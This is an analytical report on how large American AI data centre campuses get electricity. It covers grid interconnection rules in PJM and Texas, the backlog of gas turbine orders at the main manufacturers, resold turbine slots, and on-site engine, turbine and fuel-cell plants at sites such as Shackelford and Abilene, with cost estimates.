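PJM has had less success in controlling demand. It proposed that, in a shortage, it would first cut off large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted FERC to establish that PJM may reject large loads. A company can therefore still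 connect a campus in a region that is short of capacity, and other customers share the risk of a shortage.

### Batch Zero and the pause in Texas

Texas is replacing its separate studies with a joint one. State regulators approved the first round, called Batch Zero, in June 2026. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), projects already far advanced keep their place without further study. ERCOT studies a second group together and gives each project an allowance in megawatts for each of the next six years. The developer then has 30 days to sign. All other projects wait for a later batch.

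Developers can also accept restrictions in the hope of getting more power or getting it earlier. A campus with its own generation can become a "withdrawal-limited private use network", which limits how much power it draws from the grid. A campus without generation can become a "provisional controllable load resource", which cuts its consumption when ERCOT tells it to. The withdrawal limit has been available since July 2026. ERCOT expected the software for controllable loads to take 8 to 12 months and scheduled it for 2027.

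On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. Seventeen large data centres and cryptocurrency sites, with a combined planned demand of 6,608 MW, needed only that approval, or would by the end of the year. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

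ERCOT is due to report on 10 December, and regulators will meet a week later. In August, ERCOT was still aiming to deliver the Batch Zero results by 9 April 2027, but it did not rule out a delay. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with roughly 200 GW of demand. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail or do not answer, which may eventually help serious developers. Off-grid sites do not need ERCOT's permission to switch on, and OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County was preparing to start up while the pause was in force.

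### Flexible demand

The grid has to be large enough for a few hours of extreme demand each year, and much of it is idle most of the time. A campus that can switch off during those peak hours could in principle connect before anyone builds new power plants. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American system could supply 76 GW of new load if those customers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption. For a campus that otherwise runs at full power, that is equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year.

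Losing 22 hours of grid power in order to connect a year sooner looks like a very good trade for an AI company. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing at tens of billions of dollars a year. At $20 billion a year, stopping work for 22 hours would cost about $50 million, while connecting a year late would cost the full $20 billion. The campus might not have to stop at all, because it could run on batteries or its own generators.

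Computers can reduce their power use on request. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most important jobs running. But a gigawatt campus has thousands of times as many chips, and a single training run may use most of them at once.

SPP already sells large loads an interruptible service, which FERC approved in June 2026. Customers get power when the network has some available, for at most seven years, and are supposed to use that time to secure permanent supply. SPP normally limits changes in a large load's consumption to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would need 50 minutes to shut down, so it could help on a hot evening that had been forecast but much less in a sudden failure.

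Norris and colleagues' estimate is also a kind of upper bound, because it compares demand with supply and leaves out bottlenecks in the network. A campus behind an overloaded line would have to switch off more often. A flexible campus would also still need its own substation and transformers, which can take years. Each flexible customer that connects uses up some of the idle capacity, so the hours of interruption increase for all of them. Norris and colleagues' estimate rises to 126 GW only if the new customers give up 1% of their annual consumption, equivalent to about 88 hours a year at full load.

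Flexible service therefore shortens the wait for power plants and for some network upgrades. In an opinion piece, *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026) predicts that customers who are ready to adjust their power use will get power first. That is plausible, but the rules in PJM and Texas are too new to have a track record.

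### How the largest sites get grid power

Legally, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin are both ordinary utility customers. Indiana Michigan Power, which serves New Carlisle, expected its peak demand to grow from about 2.8 GW in 2024 to more than 7 GW around 2030, mostly because of data centres. Under a tariff that Indiana approved in 2025, a new customer of this size commits for at least 12 years after a ramp-up period and pays for at least 80% of the capacity it reserves. The utility also arranged to buy an existing 870 MW gas plant in Ohio, which gives it capacity quickly but adds nothing to PJM's total supply.

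We Energies supplies power to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The state had prepared the site for a huge Foxconn factory, most of which Foxconn never built. The transmission company had already installed a high-voltage substation there, so Microsoft started with equipment that other developers wait years for. We Energies needs more generation for the later buildings, and in 2025 Wisconsin's regulators approved about 1,100 MW of gas turbines at Oak Creek, which should start up in 2027 and 2028.

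Meta's Hyperion had no such head start, because the local utility in rural northeastern Louisiana's Richland Parish, Entergy Louisiana, had far too little spare capacity for a 2 GW campus. In October 2024 Entergy asked the state for permission to build three combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine. They have a total capacity of 2,262 MW and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. Regulators approved them in August 2025, along with new high-voltage equipment. Two of the plants will be near the campus and should open in late 2028. The third, in southern Louisiana, should open in 2029.

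The two northern plants need a new gas supply. The pipeline company Energy Transfer is building a 12-mile branch from its Tiger pipeline, and its 20-year contract with Entergy starts in February 2028. The contract provides 250,000 million British thermal units of gas a day, enough to run about 1.6 GW of efficient plants at full output. This is slightly more than the two plants can use. The branch could carry up to four times as much, which leaves room for growth. In March 2026, Entergy and Meta announced plans for seven more gas plants totaling about 5.2 GW.

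Hyperion is a grid customer for which the utility, Entergy, is building new gas plants. Entergy owns the plants, and one of them is at the other end of the state, so its power can reach Meta only through the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues misleadingly describe Hyperion as a site with dedicated gas plants instead of a near-term grid connection.

Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first phase in January 2028, a month before the gas contract begins and most of a year before the first plants open. Unless Meta brings in temporary generators, the first buildings will have to run on Entergy's existing plants. Under the newer plan, the full campus would need about 2.5 GW of facility power even with efficient cooling, which is more than the three approved plants can supply. At PJM's rating for gas, those plants would count for only about 1.8 GW, although Louisiana is in a different grid region with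 its own ratings.

Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, about half the life of a gas plant. If Meta leaves after that, Entergy's other customers may have to pay for plants they do not need. A utility and its regulators have to accept that risk before a campus like Hyperion can go ahead, and regulators in some states will be less willing than Louisiana's.

### Do the largest buyers wait seven years?

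The often-repeated figure of a seven-year wait for a grid connection comes from northern Virginia, the most crowded data centre market in the world, and CSIS gives it as the longest wait there, not the average. Developers accept long waits in Virginia to be near its fibre networks and existing data centres. But a campus for training AI models can go almost anywhere, and the companies that build the largest ones choose places where they can get power sooner.

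The record so far fits this. Within three years of first clearing land, New Carlisle could draw a gigawatt and Fairwater Wisconsin had opened its first building. Entergy's first plants for Hyperion should open about four years after the utility applied to build them. The true waits are somewhat longer than the construction times, because companies talk to utilities before clearing land. The sample is also biased, because a campus still waiting for a grid connection does not appear in a list of the largest sites.

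Money does not completely remove the wait for a grid connection. Utilities push back connection dates even for customers with billion-dollar commitments, and some of the richest companies have given up on the grid for particular sites. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio never to connect to PJM. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. The queues therefore affect the largest buyers mostly by changing where they build and how they get their power. An average developer with one piece of land and one utility has fewer alternatives.

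Sites with spare grid capacity will run out. A company that wants another 2 GW where the grid has no headroom needs new power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that developing a gas plant takes four years or more even on optimistic assumptions, up from about two in the past. A utility that started on such a plant in December 2026 could not expect to deliver the power before the end of 2030. Much of that time is spent waiting for the turbines.

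## The order backlog for large gas turbines

A heavy-duty gas turbine works like a jet engine. A compressor forces air into a chamber where gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins blades on a shaft that drives both the compressor and a generator. The largest models produce 400 MW or more each. On its own, the turbine converts about 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. A combined-cycle plant adds a steam turbine powered by the exhaust heat, which raises efficiency to about 60% and increases output by roughly half.

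Three companies make most large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan. Much of the reason there are so few is that the front rows of blades are hard to make. They spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as single crystals, with fine channels inside for cooling air. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply jet engine makers. A handful of suppliers forge the huge steel parts for the rotor. A new manufacturer would also need a record of running hours, because lenders don't like to finance a power plant built around an unproven turbine.

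The three makers entered the boom with factories sized for a much smaller market. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says demand averaged about 30 GW a year in the decade before the pandemic and has now passed 100 GW. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), he says the bottleneck is the capacity of the whole supply chain, not a lack of demand or capital.

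GE Vernova is expanding mostly inside its existing plants. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. These machines can raise turbine output only as far as the supply of castings and forgings allows.

Skilled construction workers are also scarce. A combined-cycle plant needs boilermakers to install the high-pressure steam parts, pipe welders whose welds must pass X-ray inspection, and millwrights to align the turbine to within thousandths of an inch. Holbrook and colleagues note that the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers and that the government expects the number to fall. They estimate that construction needs about half a worker per megawatt at its peak, so a 3 GW plant would need around 1,500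 people.

### From a reservation to a working plant

A buyer usually starts by paying a fee for a slot reservation, which holds a place in the maker's production schedule, and later signs a firm order for a particular machine. Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter of 2026. Conversions leave the combined total of reservations and orders unchanged, so firm orders can jump without any new customers.

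While waiting for the turbine, the developer can obtain permits, arrange a gas supply, build the foundations and work on the grid connection. But after the turbine arrives, a combined-cycle plant needs at least another year of assembly and testing. Workers have to connect the turbine to a boiler several storeys high, a steam turbine and a cooling system, and get them all running together before the plant can sell reliable power. A three-year wait for the turbine therefore means a plant in a little over four years, and a five-year wait means six or more. Cavada says that lead times for new installations have grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more. Entergy's first plants for Hyperion, at about four years from application to opening, are near the fast end of the range.

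A buyer in a hurry can run the gas turbines alone at first and add the steam equipment later. This wastes fuel, but many AI companies would accept that. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at Siemens Energy, says speed is "currently more critical than efficiency" for customers, especially those building data centres.

### The order books

GE Vernova's total of gas turbine orders and reservations more than doubled in the year to June 2026. GE Vernova (2025) reported 55 GW for June 2025 and 62 GW for September. The total was 83 GW by December, and chief executive Scott Strazik told investors he expected about 100 GW by the end of 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026). It reached that level by March and rose to 116 GW in June, after the company signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW in the quarter.

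| Maker | Firm orders, June 2026 | Orders and reservations together | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW (June 2026) | 20 GW (rate planned for the third quarter of 2026) |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90 to 100 GW (forecast for September 2026) | 15 to 16 GW |
| Mitsubishi | 32 to 35 GW | – | Aims to double its 2024 capacity |

Siemens Energy has a larger backlog of firm orders than GE Vernova. Headlines usually compare GE Vernova's 116 GW with Siemens Energy's 69 GW, but only GE Vernova's figure includes reservations. Siemens Energy had a backlog of about 60 GW in March, then took orders for 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, which is consistent with the 69 GW total.

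Mitsubishi's figure is less certain. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives it as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025. The totals also combine turbines of different sizes. In the second quarter, for example, GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 smaller aeroderivative ones.

The autumn results were more mixed. On 28 October, Strazik told investors that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). GE Vernova's total orders still rose 96% from a year earlier to $29.3 billion, according to the German market note *GE Vernova* (2026), but that includes grid equipment, servicing and wind turbines. Siemens Energy closed its financial year in September with a record order book. Its profit margin before special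 items more than doubled, to 12.4%, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

### How long is the wait?

Dividing the order book by yearly output gives a first estimate of the wait. For GE Vernova, that is 116 ÷ 20, or 5.8 years, though counting only firm orders it is 53 ÷ 20, or 2.7 years. Siemens Energy's firm orders alone equal 4.3 to 4.6 years of output.

Dividing the 116 GW by annual output assumes that output stays constant, but GE Vernova plans to raise it to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those targets, the company could deliver the 116 GW by early 2031, about 4.6 years after June 2026. The 3 GW it shipped in the second quarter equals only 12 GW a year, half the 2028 target.

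Customers also order turbines for particular delivery dates rather than taking the next machine available, and some choose a date years away because their site won't be ready sooner. This is probably why Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, gave a wait of about three years in August, well below the 4.3 to 4.6 years found by dividing the order book by annual output. GE Vernova's orders, by contrast, extend further than its order book and output targets imply. If output rose in a straight line between the targets, the June order book would fill only about a tenth of 2031's production, but Strazik said in July that the company was more than halfway to being contracted for that year. Either output will rise more slowly than that, or GE Vernova still has some earlier slots open.

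Statements from a single company can differ by years too. In April, one of Siemens Energy's American sales executives said the company's production was sold out and it was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). In June, Hang said the company was booked out until the 2028 financial year, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. They may have had different models or markets in mind, and a developer would have to ask for a quotation to know when it could get a turbine.

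An ordinary customer who orders from GE Vernova today should still expect a turbine in about 2031 and a combined-cycle plant in 2032 or later. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that in July the company was already taking reservations for 2031. Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034.

### One campus as a share of one maker's output

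Consider a campus with 2.3 GW of IT power, about the size that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin, running entirely on heavy-duty turbines. At the usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, it needs this much facility power:

2.3 × 1.2 = 2.8 GW

2.3 × 1.4 = 3.2 GW

With 400 MW machines, that is seven or eight turbines. A campus without a grid connection also needs spares so it can keep running when one turbine is under repair and another fails. Two spares raise the total to nine or ten turbines, or 3.6 to 4.0 GW.

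| GE Vernova's planned output | Share without spares | Share with two spares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GW a year (2026) | 14 to 16% | 18 to 20% |
| 24 GW a year (2028) | 12 to 13% | 15 to 17% |
| 30 GW a year (2030) | 9 to 11% | 12 to 13% |

The campus would therefore take between a tenth and a fifth of one company's output for one year, or about half that share each year if its buildings open over two years. A combined-cycle plant would need fewer gas turbines, because steam turbines supply about a third of its power. A plant of 2.8 to 3.2 GW without spares would need about 2 GW of gas turbines, or a tenth of GE Vernova's annual output at the 2026 rate.

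So turbines can be in short supply for years while the largest single buyer gets all it needs. The shortage then falls on buyers with less money or less urgent needs. Bruch said in August that so much capacity was going to data centres and the United States that many customers with other uses for turbines had put off their decisions.

There are many such customers to outbid. Siemens Energy forecasts a world market of 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW has little to do with AI and comes largely from countries replacing coal with gas. S&P Global describes the forecast as annual additions, but it is probably better read as what customers would like to buy, because Siemens Energy and GE Vernova together make only about 36 GW a year. The example campus would account for about 3% of the forecast market.

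The calculation works much less well for several campuses than for one. Five campuses of this size ordering from GE Vernova for the same year would take 70 to 80% of its output at the 2026 rate, even without spares. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and SpaceXAI all want sites of 1.5 GW or more, and they compete with each other and with utilities. Some of these sites won't depend on new turbines, though, because they will get power from existing plants through the grid.

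GE Vernova has already contracted most of its production through 2030, so a company can't simply order even a tenth of next year's turbines. Unless it reserved turbines earlier, it has to buy another customer's slot or make a deal with a company that has turbines on order. Meta gets its plants through Entergy. Microsoft signed for 2.7 GW of on-site generation with the oil company Chevron in 2026, which is nearly enough for the example campus if it has no spare turbines. Google is pairing more than 1 GW of Mitsubishi's heavy-duty turbines with fuel cells in Wyoming.

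### Resold slots and speculative orders

An owner who has no use for a slot, for example because a project has lost its financing or its site, can sell it. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing secondary market in which owners assign their slots to other buyers. In the clearest public case, the price was 16% above the fixed price in the original contract, or 46% above it with all costs included. Buyers can get a turbine within about two years instead of about five.

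One sale is weak evidence of a market price, but even the higher figure is small for an AI company. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid campus costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $11.5 billion for 2.3 GW. A 46% premium on the whole plant would add $5.3 billion, though the actual increase would be smaller because the premium applies only to the turbines. By Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the rest of the campus costs about $87 billion, so the premium would add at most 6% to the total cost. At the earlier figure of $20 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year, the campus would earn $5.3 billion in about six weeks. If the resold slot lets the campus open even one year earlier, the added revenue would be many times the premium.

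A utility can't make the same calculation, because it earns far less than $20 billion a year from a gigawatt and has to justify the price of a plant to regulators, who protect customers from high bills. Rising prices therefore tend to move turbines from utilities to AI companies. In January, Strazik said new reservations were priced another 10 to 20 points above the orders already in the backlog, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

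Resale has also attracted speculators. Some have paid deposits on turbines or promised to buy a minimum number, mostly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a site for them, and a few have made a good profit. Because of their orders, the backlog overstates the number of future power plants. But as long as the factory builds the turbine, someone with a site can still buy it, most likely an AI company in a hurry. Speculation mainly lengthens the wait and raises the price for everyone who would have bought at the factory price.

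Turbine makers face the risk that speculators and failed developers will all try to give up their production slots at once. A slot is worth a premium only while new ones are years away. If the wait shortened, owners might let their reservations lapse and lose their deposits, and GE Vernova's 63 GW of reservations could shrink much faster than its 53 GW of firm orders.

### Have orders peaked?

In July, analysts asked Strazik whether turbine orders would peak in 2026. He answered that the world was in "the early stages of this electricity investment super cycle", according to Turbomachinery Magazine, and said that talks with customers already extended to 2032 and beyond. Siemens Energy had just raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW and saw no slowdown. Makers have an interest in saying this because it supports turbine prices and their own share prices.

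GE Vernova's target already implied slower growth. The company expected to have at least 125 GW under contract by December, only 9 GW more than in June, after adding 33 GW in the first half of the year. If it ships about 10 GW in the second half, it would need to sign only 19 GW in those six months to reach the target, less than it signed in the second quarter alone. The slowdown that Strazik reported in October was therefore not a complete surprise, although the target was a minimum.

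The drop in orders could be due to weaker demand or to manufacturers having fewer early delivery slots left to sell. A developer who needs power in 2028 has little reason to reserve a turbine for 2031, and a utility may not yet know what it will need in 2032. Strazik said in July that he needed more time before he could say when customers would sign for 2032. Resale premiums should hold up if early slots are still scarce and fall if demand is weakening, but there are too few public sales to tell which is happening.

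Some investors are already doubtful. The research firm SRH AlsterResearch kept its recommendation to sell Siemens Energy shares in November despite the record order book, according to *Siemens Energy Aktie* (2026). Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks that GE Vernova's expansion from 20 to 30 GW a year will depend on firm future orders. That seems right, since the makers remember having more factory capacity than orders in the last decade. They have enough money to expand. GE Vernova doubled its share buyback in October (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*) and agreed to spend $9 billion on a maker of high-voltage equipment. Siemens Energy announced a further buyback of up to €9 billion.

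A fall in orders would help the largest AI companies in the short run, because slots would come free sooner and cost less. It could hurt them later if the makers dropped their plans to expand. But even if GE Vernova made 20 GW of turbines in 2030 instead of 30 GW, a 2.3 GW campus with two spare turbines would need no more than a fifth of that output.

Smaller machines could also take some of the orders. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that Strazik argued data centres' rush for power favoured aeroderivative turbines for now, but heavy-duty turbines would win in the 2030s because they are cheaper to own and run. He expected mobile generators and fuel cells to do little harm to GE Vernova's business because they cost more per megawatt and more to fuel. But a company that needs a campus running in 2028 cares more about the delivery date than the higher cost, and AI developers have been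 moving their orders towards piston engines, which they can get years sooner.

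## Power plants built on site from small turbines, engines and fuel cells

The piston engines in these plants, which the industry calls reciprocating engines, work like car engines, but they burn natural gas and each one turns a generator. They run at about 600 to 700°C, much cooler than a gas turbine, so manufacturers can build them mostly from cast iron, steel and aluminium and don't depend on the few foundries that cast turbine blades. Many models are closely related to ship engines or to the diesel generators that data centres already keep for emergencies, so plenty of companies know how to make them.

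Developers also buy small turbines and fuel cells. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine that drives a generator instead of an aircraft. Small industrial turbines work the same way but are built for use on the ground, which makes them simpler to service and a little less efficient. A fuel cell produces electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air moves through a hot ceramic layer and combines with hydrogen from the gas, which also produces water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy has nearly all the fuel cell orders from data centres.

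### Size, delivery time and cost

Most of the figures in the table come from Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Installation | Efficiency | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks | 33 to 40% | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Small industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | 12 to 36 months | Weeks | Slightly lower | $1,500 to $1,800 |
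| High-speed engine | 3 to 5 MW | 15 to 24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted | About 40% | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Medium-speed engine | 7 to 20 MW | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months | About 40% | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | – | Weeks | 49 to 57% | $3,000 to $4,000 |

The efficiencies are rough. Pandey and colleagues put a combined-cycle plant at 50 to 80% more efficient than a turbine alone, so if the full plant reaches 60%, the turbine alone reaches 33 to 40%. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of engines, which implies an efficiency of about 40%. At that efficiency, an engine plant burns 50% more gas than a 60% efficient combined-cycle plant with the same output.

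These delivery times are a year old, and those for turbines are probably too short now. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that turbines had sold out and that the first free slots were after 2030. They did not distinguish small turbines from large ones. Utilities rarely buy piston engines, so AI companies face much less competition for them. A company in a hurry can also rent generating equipment. For the first Colossus, xAI rented 16 MW turbines that arrived on trucks, along with 34 truck-mounted engines.

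Fuel cells cost about twice as much as engines, and their stacks, the parts that make the electricity, last only five or six years. But they use less gas and emit far less of the pollution that air permits limit.

A plant has to keep running when one unit is under repair and another fails, so the spare capacity it needs depends on the size of its units. Two heavy-duty turbines could together be 800 MW. Pandey and colleagues compare smaller machines for a data centre that needs 200 MW of facility power. It could use nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, with seven running near full output and two in reserve, or 26 engines of 11 MW, with 23 running at about 80% and three in reserve. The turbine plant has 35% more capacity than the load and the engine plant 43% more. The engine plant's larger margin is partly a choice, because engines lose little efficiency at part load and need less maintenance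 if they run below their limit. Turbines lose output in a hot climate, where the same data centre would need ten or eleven.

### The makers' expansion plans

Engine makers are expanding faster than the makers of heavy-duty turbines. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines used at several AI campuses, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues reported that Caterpillar would double its engine output by 2030. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues put Caterpillar's target for large engines at nearly three times the 2024 level. Over the same period, the Finnish ship engine maker Wärtsilä went from promising small increases to expanding aggressively. Bloom, which makes fuel cells, said it could reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

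New suppliers are also entering the market. Mesa Power Solutions has opened a $70 million factory in Wyoming that raises its output of gas generators to 2 GW a year, according to POWER Magazine's *Mesa Power Solutions Expands With $70 Million Wyoming Manufacturing Campus* (2026). Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, has sold 1.2 GW of turbines to the developer Crusoe, but it was still testing the engine when Pandey and colleagues wrote. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

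Each of these companies' output is still small compared with the needs of the largest campuses. The example campus with 2.3 GW of IT power needs 2.8 to 3.2 GW of facility power. With 10 to 17% in spare engines, it would need 3.0 to 3.8 GW of generation, or between 700 and 900 engines of 4.25 MW. That is about all INNIO could make in 2025 and a third of its planned output in 2030. If the campus used large turbines instead, it would need only a tenth to a fifth of GE Vernova's annual output of them.

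A buyer can get around this by ordering over several years or from several makers. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, built by the pipeline company Williams, has 15 turbines of three different models and 15 piston engines. Together they have 306 MW of capacity to supply 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues think Williams took what it could get in time and accepted more complicated maintenance.

### Shackelford, Abilene and Armstrong County

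OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, called Stargate Frontier, is the largest test of piston engines so far. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, and VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from its own generators under long contracts, is building the plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe more than five hundred engines of 4.25 MW for 1.4 GW of IT power. With exactly 500:

500 × 4.25 = 2,125 MW

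2,125 − 1,400 = 725 MW

The remaining 725 MW has to cover cooling, electrical losses and engines that are out of service. The number of engines left in reserve depends on how much power cooling uses and on which figure for the fleet's capacity is right. Pandey and colleagues give 2.3 GW. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), by Cleanview founder Michael Thomas, reports that Texas issued a permit on 19 November for 620 engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW.

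| Size of the plant | Left over if facility power is 1.2 times IT power (1,680 MW) | Left over if it is 1.4 times IT power (1,960 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,125 MW (500 engines) | 445 MW, or about 105 engines | 165 MW, or about 39 engines |
| 2,300 MW (about 540 engines) | 620 MW, or about 146 engines | 340 MW, or about 80 engines |
| 2,582 MW (620 engines) | 902 MW, or about 217 engines | 622 MW, or about 149 engines |

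The right-hand column is more realistic, since Pandey and colleagues assume a ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 for the Texas heat. At 1.5, a plant with 500 engines would have only six to spare.

Holbrook and colleagues illustrate maintenance schedules with 8,000 running hours a year, which would leave each engine idle about 9% of the time. If all the idle time were for repairs, 43 of 500 engines would be out on average, slightly more than the 39 spares. A fleet of 620 would have 149 spares, well above the 54 engines out on average, and mechanics can do much of the planned work in cooler months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports much higher downtime for gas plants, which it says are typically out of service for a third or more of the year. If a third of Shackelford's 620 engines were out at once, the rest would produce 1,720 MW, enough for the campus only if its cooling were very efficient. A rate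 that high seems unlikely for engines that a crew can service one at a time.

There seems to be no public confirmation yet that the plant is generating power. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start very soon. On 20 November, Thomas said construction was well underway but didn't mention any running engines. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered only 210 engines totalling 709 MW, so an autumn start could have powered at most 500 to 590 MW of IT equipment.

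On-site power has a smaller role at the OpenAI campus in Abilene. Crusoe installed ten turbines there, five from GE Vernova and five from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines, with a combined capacity of about 360 MW. The campus has 824 MW of IT power and needs up to 1,150 MW in total, so the turbines could supply about a third of its peak demand. They served as bridge power and can become the backup, which saved Crusoe the cost of diesel generators.

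Google used to be the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site. It is now installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. If Google keeps the same reserve as in the 200 MW example and its cooling is as efficient as usual, the plant could support about 570 MW of IT power.

### What an earlier start is worth

Holbrook and colleagues say that an AI company can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power by selling access to its models, at gross margins above 90%. On those numbers, the company would earn back the $5 billion cost of an off-grid power plant in about 20 days and would be willing to pay twice that cost to open a few months sooner.

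The figure of $100 billion per gigawatt a year is hard to reconcile with what companies pay for the same computers. Nine months earlier, the same research firm estimated that an AI cloud earns $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt a year from renting out its chips. The newer figure is what customers pay for the answers the chips produce, and it holds only if nearly all the chips serve paying customers at full price, day and night. Chips that train models or serve free users bring in nothing directly. According to Holbrook and colleagues, OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle more than $150 billion for Shackelford and a New Mexico campus with 1.3 GW, or about $56 billion per gigawatt over the whole contract. If the contract lasts five years, that is $11 billion per gigawatt a year. If OpenAI earned $100 billion per gigawatt a year, it would recover the full cost of the contract in seven months.

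So $100 billion is better treated as a ceiling, and the case for speed should also hold at $11 billion. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a plant instead of $5 billion, opens a year earlier and gains $11 billion in rent. Its servers cost $26 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so if they last five years, they lose about $5.2 billion of their value in a year of use. That leaves $5.8 billion, only $0.8 billion more than the extra spending on the plant, before paying for fuel and staff. Gaining one year is roughly break-even, while gaining two or three would clearly be profitable. If waiting costs $20 billion a year, the figure used earlier, gaining even one year is enough to justify the more expensive plant.

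Buyers do seem to gain that much time. The power companies Vistra and Helix and the oil producer Diamondback are developing 486 MW for an unnamed AI lab near Midland, Texas. EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first phase is due in late 2027 and a grid connection in 2029 at the earliest. Proctor's *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that ERock, formerly Enchanted Rock, has an order for generators at what appears to be the same site. Its units produce only half a megawatt each.

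### Running a plant without a grid

When someone switches on a large machine connected to the grid, thousands of generators slow down very slightly, and their controls add fuel. An off-grid plant has far less spinning mass, so the same machine slows its generators much more. If their speed drifts too far from normal, equipment shuts down to prevent damage.

Training makes this harder because the chips in a cluster all stop calculating at once to exchange results, so the whole site's power use can jump up and down. At Colossus 1, it changed by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That is 3 to 6% of the site's present IT power.

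Load swings this fast can damage a turbine. The shaft between the turbine and its generator twists slightly when the load rises and springs back when it falls. If the load changes at close to one of the shaft's natural frequencies, the twisting grows with each swing and wears out the metal early. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to deal with this problem. The batteries charge when the chips pause and discharge when they start again, which keeps the load on the generators nearly steady.

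Other developers use flywheels, heavy wheels that store energy for 5 to 30 seconds, or synchronous condensers. A synchronous condenser is a freely spinning generator with no engine attached, which steadies the voltage and adds a few seconds of inertia. VoltaGrid pairs its engines with synchronous condensers. Besides smoothing the load, batteries on site can replace diesel backup and make gas generation run better (S&P Global, 2026). The finance chief of Liberty Energy, a company that supplies power to data centres, said in July that its clients' battery capacity averages half their gas capacity, which adds a good deal to the price of a plant.

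A site powered only by batteries, solar panels and fuel cells could fail to disconnect a short circuit. Circuit breakers usually detect a short circuit by the surge of current. Engines and turbines briefly push five to ten times their normal current into a fault, which is easy to detect. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through electronics that limit the current to between 1.2 and 2 times normal, which a breaker may not be able to tell from a heavy load. The site can add synchronous condensers to supply the missing current.

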